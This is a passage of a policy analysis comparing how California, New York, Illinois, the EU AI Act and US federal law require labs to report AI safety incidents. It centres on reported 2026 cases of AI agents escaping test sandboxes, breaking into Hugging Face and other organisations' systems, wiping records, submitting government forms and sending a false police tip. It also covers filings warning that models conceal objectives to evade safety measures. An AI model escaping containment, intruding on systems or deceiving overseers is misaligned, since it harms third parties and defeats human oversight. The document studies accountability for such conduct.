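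A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that California's law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident they are involved in. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong, though unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because it had several triggers. The two statements are compatible, since the law could be worth having and still be narrower than he wanted. But Wiener was running for Congress when he made both, and no official has checked whether the vetoed bill would have applied.

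Bauer-Kahan made a different criticism, telling Snow that what OpenAI had promised to publish would probably help the state more than anything it would get under SB 53. Even if Snow had ruled the other way, OpenAI's mandatory report could have been only a page long.

### The three laws compared

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that it follows the model of the California and New York laws. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University, says the three laws appear coordinated and share their scope, definitions and core obligations. The table below combines these accounts with a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. A dash marks a point the comparisons do not cover.

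| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Shared scope | Shared scope |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
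| Recipient | Cal OES; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law |
| Required content | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Little more than a date and short summary | Little more than a date and short summary |
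| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | — | Limits on sharing assessments of internal use |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | — |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments agreed with the governor later made the fines much lower.

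The shorter deadline could matter even for a lab that acts quickly. Anthropic found its three cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July. California's deadline, had it applied, would have been 8 August. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 27 July, the day Anthropic was notifying the three organisations, and it could have filed a brief confidential notice that day. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later, within both deadlines. Neither deadline would have shortened the weeks that passed before the labs discovered the incidents.

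California requires every frontier developer to report, but its fine for failing to report applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For them, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The computing threshold leaves out some models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's three cases was not a frontier model, and asked whether the amount of training that defines a frontier model was set at the right level. If she was using the term as the law does, SB 53 would have encouraged but not required a report of that case, whatever harm the model had done.

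Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an independent third party to audit a lab's safety practices. An auditor with access to test logs might come across an incident that the lab had missed or kept quiet about, though the auditor's job is to examine practices, not to look for incidents.

More states may pass AI safety laws, but those laws won't necessarily require labs to report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, alongside the three laws, as signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, which describe how labs manage severe risks. States could agree on publishing frameworks and still differ on which incidents a lab must report.

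### What Cal OES receives, and what outsiders can see

California also requires large developers to report to Cal OES when no incident has occurred. They must send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

In principle, a containment failure could appear in one of these summaries without qualifying as a critical safety incident. If a breakout led a lab to conclude that its internal testing had become more dangerous, the lab ought to mention it. But the summary covers the lab's assessment of risk and need not list what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena also warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, a company has an incentive to do the assessment less rigorously or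 not at all. The summaries are also sent only every three months, so the information could arrive long after anyone could use it to stop an intrusion.

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from its public records law. Within the state's Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither has a duty to tell the company whose systems an AI agent entered, or that company's insurer.

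Anyone may submit a report, so Hugging Face could have filed one about the intrusion into its systems. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Hugging Face would also have struggled in July to explain why the incident qualified, because it did not yet know whose model was responsible.

There is no public evidence that any lab has filed a report, and outsiders can't check because the reports are exempt from public records requests. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any lab had filed one, he did not answer yes or no. He said the public knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure, not a reporting obligation, and that his office had begun briefing developers on their duties under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

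The first official figures should come in 2027. From 1 January, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A count above zero would show that at least one lab or member of the public had used the system, but would not identify who. Zero would be as ambiguous as a single lab's silence, and could also mean that labs had decided their incidents did not qualify. New York opened its reporting portal in November 2026, ahead of its January start.

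### Why legislators set the bar so high

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers, including safeguards before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. A new state board would have overseen the system. According to Mission Local, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". He vetoed the bill in September 2024.

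In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, applied strict standards even to basic uses of them, and lacked a basis in evidence. He did not single out incident reporting. He also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but the law he signed a year later requires actual harm in three of its four categories of reportable incident.

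The June 2025 report of the working group that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, to gather as much evidence as possible. SB 53 adopted that structure. But amendments in early September 2025, made to address opponents' concerns, narrowed some incident categories to events that result in harm. They also removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The bill did become stricter in one respect, because the threshold for a catastrophe was lowered from the 100 deaths it had been in July, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer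 Protection.

Industry groups objected even to the narrower bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments could obtain the internal-use summaries. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the reporting mandates vague and said they would create "a new layer of operational burdens". In a letter to the governor that August, OpenAI (2025) stressed that California's rules should support American economic competitiveness.

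Filing a report is a small burden, since a developer only has to supply a date, a short description and two other items, and can amend the report later. Deciding what to report could be more of a burden. Agents do unexpected things in tests all the time, and if labs could be fined for each one they failed to report, they would have to investigate large numbers of trivial events, and a state emergency office would have to read the results. But the deception category does not avoid this work, since a lab still needs an investigation and a legal opinion to find out whether it applies. A plainer trigger, such as entry into an outside organisation's systems, would be easier to apply and would cover more incidents.

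Defenders of the law mostly defend its general approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that without it competition could push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Both are good reasons for a transparency law, but neither explains why such a law should include a threshold of death or injury. Wiener gave a more practical explanation, telling KQED that he had worked to produce a bill that was meaningful "and that he [Newsom] would sign".

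The threshold also fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. Acting too early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave society exposed, so the state should gather evidence first. The study concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to Snow, the government learned of the most informative events of the law's first summer because companies chose to publish them.

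Changing what counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 would take a new bill. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but that is only partly true of the trigger. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, but this doesn't let it change the definition of an incident.

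There is some support for stronger rules. Snow said his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change, and OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach. In September, Wiener, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech asked the labs to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

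## The EU AI Act and the meaning of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act sets a lower and vaguer threshold than the three state laws. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and to report "relevant information" about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the wording. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Wei and Heim found that only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

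A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that Article 55 covers a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). A company with annual revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

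Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Hugging Face breach happened between those dates. When OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July 2026, any duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for not reporting it.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

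- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The property category in Article 3(49) is much broader than anything in the state laws. It would very probably cover the agent that wiped $900 million of a shipping company's records, which California's loss-of-control category would not. But California's law has a category for models that deceive their developers, which can apply before anyone is hurt, and Article 3(49) has no equivalent. Under the article's plain wording, an agent that leaves its sandbox and operates on the internet for a week without damaging anything has not caused a serious incident.

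The Act does not define how much harm counts as "serious". DLA Piper notes that businesses have widely criticised the definition for using undefined or vague terms.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Much of the published guidance on serious incidents concerns a different duty, Article 73, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that these providers report to national market surveillance authorities instead of the AI Office. An agent on a hacking test at a lab isn't a high-risk system in this sense, even if it is dangerous.

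After reporting an incident under Article 73, a provider must immediately investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Article 55 does not expressly require an investigation. Article 73 also sets deadlines for reporting and allows providers to submit an incomplete first report to meet them. The European Commission originally expected these rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk regime to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

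The two duties share the definition in Article 3(49), so guidance on one can help with the other. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system meant to reveal harmful patterns. According to Taylor Wessing, the seriousness of harm to property under the guidance depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. These criteria are useful for interpreting "serious", but the guidance is still a draft, and the Commission wrote it for a different kind of product.

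### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further than the Act in a way that matters for containment failures. Its deadlines cover the harms in Article 3(49) and also serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

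| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the lab learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the lab must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Code also calls for much more information than the state laws do, including the chain of events, the root cause, and any pattern of near misses that seems connected.

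The five-day deadline would have been tight but workable in the summer's cases. OpenAI learned of its models' role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its first report would have been due on 25 July. Anthropic found its three cases on 24 July and would have had until 29 July to report them, one day before it published.

The Code does not have the force of the Act, and signing it is voluntary. A lab that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, while one that does not must show compliance another way, as Mätzler also describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. The Code cannot add a fifth harm to Article 3(49), so a signatory could in principle dispute that a cybersecurity breach alone triggers the legal duty, though it would have to explain why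 it had promised to report such breaches.

The Commission has also published guidelines on the Act's rules for general-purpose AI and a template for incident reports. In the guidelines, the Commission explains how it interprets the Act and will enforce it, but they do not bind the courts. They are most relevant to models still in development, discussed below. The template can't change what counts as a serious incident, but it may make labs less reluctant to file because, according to act legal, the Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In California, by contrast, a report has to explain why the incident qualifies.

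### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the Act required a report of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report even in this case. The legal duty depends on several premises, some more secure than others.

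Article 3(49) requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system. This wording is slightly awkward because Article 55 is about models, but the agents were models connected to tools, which makes them systems in any ordinary sense. The event counts as an incident whether or not agents that pursued their test too zealously were malfunctioning.

The system must also have led to the harm, directly or indirectly. OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is safe to assume this condition is met.

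The third premise, that one of the four harms occurred, is the weakest. Nobody was hurt. Even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, which is doubtful, the disruption was not irreversible, since the company rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials. Its public models and datasets were intact, so the harm to property does not look permanent or especially serious. A lawyer could argue that the incident harmed fundamental rights, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as one of them. The agents obtained private data, including customer datasets, but no published account establishes that those datasets held personal information.

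On the public facts, the argument that OpenAI should have reported the break-in is good under the Code but weak under Article 3(49) alone. Breaking into another company's production systems is plainly a cyberattack, and this one is hard to call trivial. OpenAI had signed the Code, so it had undertaken to report such an event whether or not one of the four harms followed. If the agents had come from a lab that had not signed, the AI Office would have to rely on the weaker argument under Article 3(49).

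Less dramatic events are harder to classify as serious incidents. Hennis concludes in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) that OpenAI's use of the German wiki fell below the Act's threshold. That seems right if the damage was mostly clutter. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site, but these would matter under the Code only if they amounted to a serious breach.

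### Models still under test

All of this assumes that the Act covers a model while its developer is testing it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore say the Act does not cover the labs' tests. If they are right, the Act excludes the setting in which most known containment failures occurred.

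There are good arguments against so broad a reading. The exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, so it would not cover tests of a model already on sale in the EU, and labs continue testing models after release. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It is less clear whether that exception applies here, because OpenAI intended a sealed test and the agents reached the real world against its wishes. A court could say that the conditions became real once the agents got out, or that the phrase covers only tests planned for real-world conditions.

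The Act's preamble also supports the broader duty. Recital 115 calls for a report where the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and development mostly happens before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and the Code's reporting commitment covers the whole lifecycle. But none of these texts can override an article of the Act.

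Whether the exclusion applies may depend on which model was running. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, as was one of the three in Anthropic's cases. If Anthropic's other two models were on the EU market at the time, the exclusion could cover one of its break-ins but not the other two, though all three had the same cause. The companies whose systems the models entered would have no way of knowing which rule applied. California avoids this problem by covering a developer from the start of training.

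### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear how useful the notice was as an early warning. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. If he is right, the official notice reached the Commission no earlier than the public announcement.

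OpenAI did not file formal reports on the two older cases, RubyGems and the German wiki. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson as confirming that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's headline presents the RubyGems omission as a breach of EU rules, but the article notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

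Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only its worst case. That is plausible, but OpenAI may instead have left out RubyGems because it saw no serious breach to report. It said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. If the outside researchers are right, the case looks much more like Hugging Face. Whether the regulator got a report therefore depended, at least at first, on OpenAI's own view of disputed facts.

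The Commission had already urged developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously, and on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told them it was "high time" to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does have that power, but threatening to use it does not clarify which events in a lab's logs are reportable.

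### The AI Office's requests for information

Accounts of what the AI Office did next differ on dates and on who received its letters, partly because it sent more than one kind of letter.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety and security, but named none. The Commission had separately asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright. Later reports that it had questioned "more than 30" companies seem to combine the two groups, so they don't show that 30 labs faced questions about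 runaway agents.

The names emerged on 9 October, when Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests. Inside IT also reports this. On the same day, she told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin.

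On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews as reporting that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

The Commission then sent at least one more round of questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates requests about the break-ins to October. The simplest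 explanation consistent with both accounts is that the August letters asked about security in general, and more specific questions about the incidents followed in the autumn. Virkkunen's descriptions of the first requests in August and October cover much the same topics, which supports this, but the Commission has not published the letters.

None of this amounts to a formal investigation, though some writers in October loosely described the EU as "investigating" the labs. On 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January.

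Formal proceedings might not settle the reporting question either. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Assessing risk is a separate duty under the Act, so the Commission could find that a lab had breached it without deciding whether the lab also had to report the break-ins. But it would first have to decide whether the exclusion for research and testing applies.

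### What the regime gives an outsider

Insurers and customers learn little directly from this reporting process. Incident reports go to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules, and the Act does not require the office to publish them, commission an independent investigation or share the lessons with other labs. Nor does it require the lab to notify the company whose systems its agents entered, although data-protection law may impose duties if personal data was involved. The public knows about OpenAI's reporting only through what Commission spokespeople have told journalists.

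Outsiders can give the AI Office information more easily than they can get information from it. The Office has opened a complaints channel for the public, another for companies that build on the labs' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers, any of which could alert it to a hidden incident. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding obligations still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

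The AI Office can ask a lab how many incidents it has had, a power that a reporting duty alone would not give it. The lab must answer "none" or give a number, and the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can issue another that carries a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv. The November questions therefore let the AI Office begin to distinguish a lab that had no incidents from one that hid them, at least for incidents the labs themselves have noticed. The questions went to two companies, and the answers remain confidential.

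## US federal rules and general disclosure law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's duty to report serious incidents, but some containment failures could fall under several older laws that require companies to disclose security incidents. In August, harmoniousdiscourse argued that all of these duties fall on the company that suffered the intrusion or held the personal data, not on the developer whose model broke in. That is right for most known cases, but less clearly so when an agent also compromises its developer's own systems. Part of the argument also relied on the labs being private companies, which is no longer true of Anthropic.

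### The SEC's four-day rule

A public company in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company and its finances, according to Merken and Scarcella. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects companies to decide without unreasonable delay but sets no deadline for the decision. In the earlier example, an agent enters a hotel chain's booking system on 1 March and the lab's lawyers conclude on 24 April that the event was serious. If the lab were listed and this happened in 2026, its disclosure would be due on 30 April, 60 days after the break-in.

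The lab might not have to disclose the break-in, however serious it is. The SEC's Regulation S-K defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that puts those systems, or the information in them, at risk. When the agent breaks into the hotel chain's systems, the hotel chain must disclose the incident if it is a listed company and the incident is material to its investors. The lab has had a cybersecurity incident only if the agent also endangered systems that the lab owns or uses.

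OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal software service a few days before they broke into Hugging Face, so if OpenAI were a listed company, it would have had an incident of its own to assess under the SEC rule. Anthropic's models left their tests through a connection that was open by mistake, which makes it harder to argue that they endangered anything belonging to Anthropic. That difference could decide whether the SEC rule applies, but it would not matter to the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

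Harm to others matters when a company judges materiality. A break-in at a hospital could bring lawsuits against the lab and drive away its customers, and investors would want to know about both. But the four-day rule requires the lab to judge materiality only if the event counts as a cybersecurity incident.

harmoniousdiscourse wrote that the rule did not apply because every firm involved was private. This was true in August of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been listed for years, and Google still took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The delay doesn't show that Google broke the rule, since it could reasonably have judged the event immaterial or outside the definition. It does suggest that listing a lab's shares will not, by itself, bring its containment failures to light quickly.

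### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The four-day rule now covers Anthropic, but it did not yet apply when Anthropic disclosed the earlier break-ins.

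Anthropic's size makes it hard to argue that an incident is material on financial grounds alone. The company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An incident that cost $80 million to clean up would use about a tenth of one per cent of that. Investors might still care about an inexpensive incident if it revealed something about the product, but Anthropic would first make that judgement privately.

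*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". It adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline. Such a decline would matter to anyone relying on Anthropic's later disclosures, because a lab that detects less misbehaviour will also report less.

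Models had already escaped controls by October, although the passage describes this as something that could happen. Anthropic reported three break-ins in July, and on 9 September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July search had missed the relevant transcripts, and staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It had notified all the affected parties by the time it published.

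US courts can treat a warning about a possible event as misleading if the event has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue such a claim against Alphabet. Google had found a flaw that exposed Google+ users' data and kept quiet about it, while Alphabet's filings still described security failures as a risk. Anthropic is in a better position because it published its break-ins before it filed. A listed lab that concealed a serious break-in would risk a claim like the one against Alphabet. Private companies must not deceive their investors either, but a listed company has far more investors who could sue.

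Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to the filing, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A company whose database Claude had entered would seem to qualify. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, and it does not require Anthropic to notify anyone.

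### Personal data and critical infrastructure

All 50 states require companies to notify individuals, and in some cases regulators, of breaches that expose certain types of personal information. Merken and Scarcella note that there is no comprehensive federal equivalent, although federal statutes impose similar duties on some companies in industries such as health care and finance. A lab would have to notify its own customers if an agent exposed their records. If the agent exposed a hotel chain's guest records, the duty would normally fall on the chain. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data.

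A victim can only meet this duty if it knows about the breach. If the production database that Claude entered in one of Anthropic's cases had held names and passport numbers, the victim company would have had to notify those people. But neither of the two organisations that had replied to Anthropic by the end of July had noticed an intrusion. Whether a victim notifies anyone may therefore depend on the developer telling it about the breach, which the developer has no legal duty to do.

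The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will create a broader duty once it takes effect. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report qualifying incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

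harmoniousdiscourse dismisses CIRCIA on the grounds that nobody has designated AI developers as critical infrastructure. That may turn out to be wrong. CISA's 2024 proposal did not depend on designating companies one by one. It would have covered most companies in a critical infrastructure sector that were too large to count as small businesses, and information technology is one of those sectors. A large lab could well have qualified. But many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope, and the final version may do so. Even a lab that fell within the rule would have to report only incidents that it experienced itself, so CIRCIA has much the same limit as the SEC rule. If an agent entered a power company's control systems, the power company would report.

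### Powers to punish and to ask questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act directly against a developer. Merken and Scarcella explain that its authority over deceptive practices could apply to a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The FTC would have a good case against a lab that assured customers its test models could not reach the internet when it knew they had done so. The case would be much weaker against a lab that had said nothing about its tests. This authority therefore makes it risky to lie about containment failures, but it does not require anyone to report them, and it may lead cautious lawyers to recommend saying less.

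The FTC also has a power similar to the one the EU's AI Office has been using. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer written questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft about their AI investments and partnerships. In principle, it could ask every American lab how many containment failures the lab had found in the past year.

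Criminal law is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, requires proof of intentional access to a computer without authorisation, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Prosecutors might still argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, according to Merken and Scarcella. Neither theory requires a lab to report an incident, and the second gives it a reason not to.

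### From the June order to the September Accord

The federal response to frontier AI began before the summer's break-ins became public, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to harmoniousdiscourse, the order set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity information and called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release. The Congressional Research Service observed that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. A review of a finished model might also not reveal what it had done during training and testing.

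The framework was still confidential in September. In a coalition letter on 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish it (ARI, 2026). While it stays confidential, outsiders can't check whether it deals with incidents or which labs have joined.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits, with internal monitoring and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The headline's "morally binding" is accurate, because the agreement is voluntary and no court will enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead,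 project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The Accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a signatory falsely told customers or investors that it was following the Accord, the FTC or the SEC could pursue it. But the Accord's reported commitments don't include telling the government about an incident.

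### "Must immediately disclose"

The government's language became stronger in October, after Anthropic disclosed more unintended behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting round restrictions on data. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

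Hoefer gives dates for two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

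The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers "must immediately disclose" such incidents and repair any damage quickly, according to Hoefer. This statement has no legal force of its own. A legal duty would require Congress to pass a law, or an agency to write a binding rule under powers Congress had already given it. Without either, ignoring the statement is not illegal, and a lab cannot be fined for it.

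The word "immediately" also doesn't specify when the reporting period begins. Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so immediate disclosure after detection would have saved only a week or two. In the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by contrast, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before telling the government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. A reporting period that began at discovery would have covered that delay.

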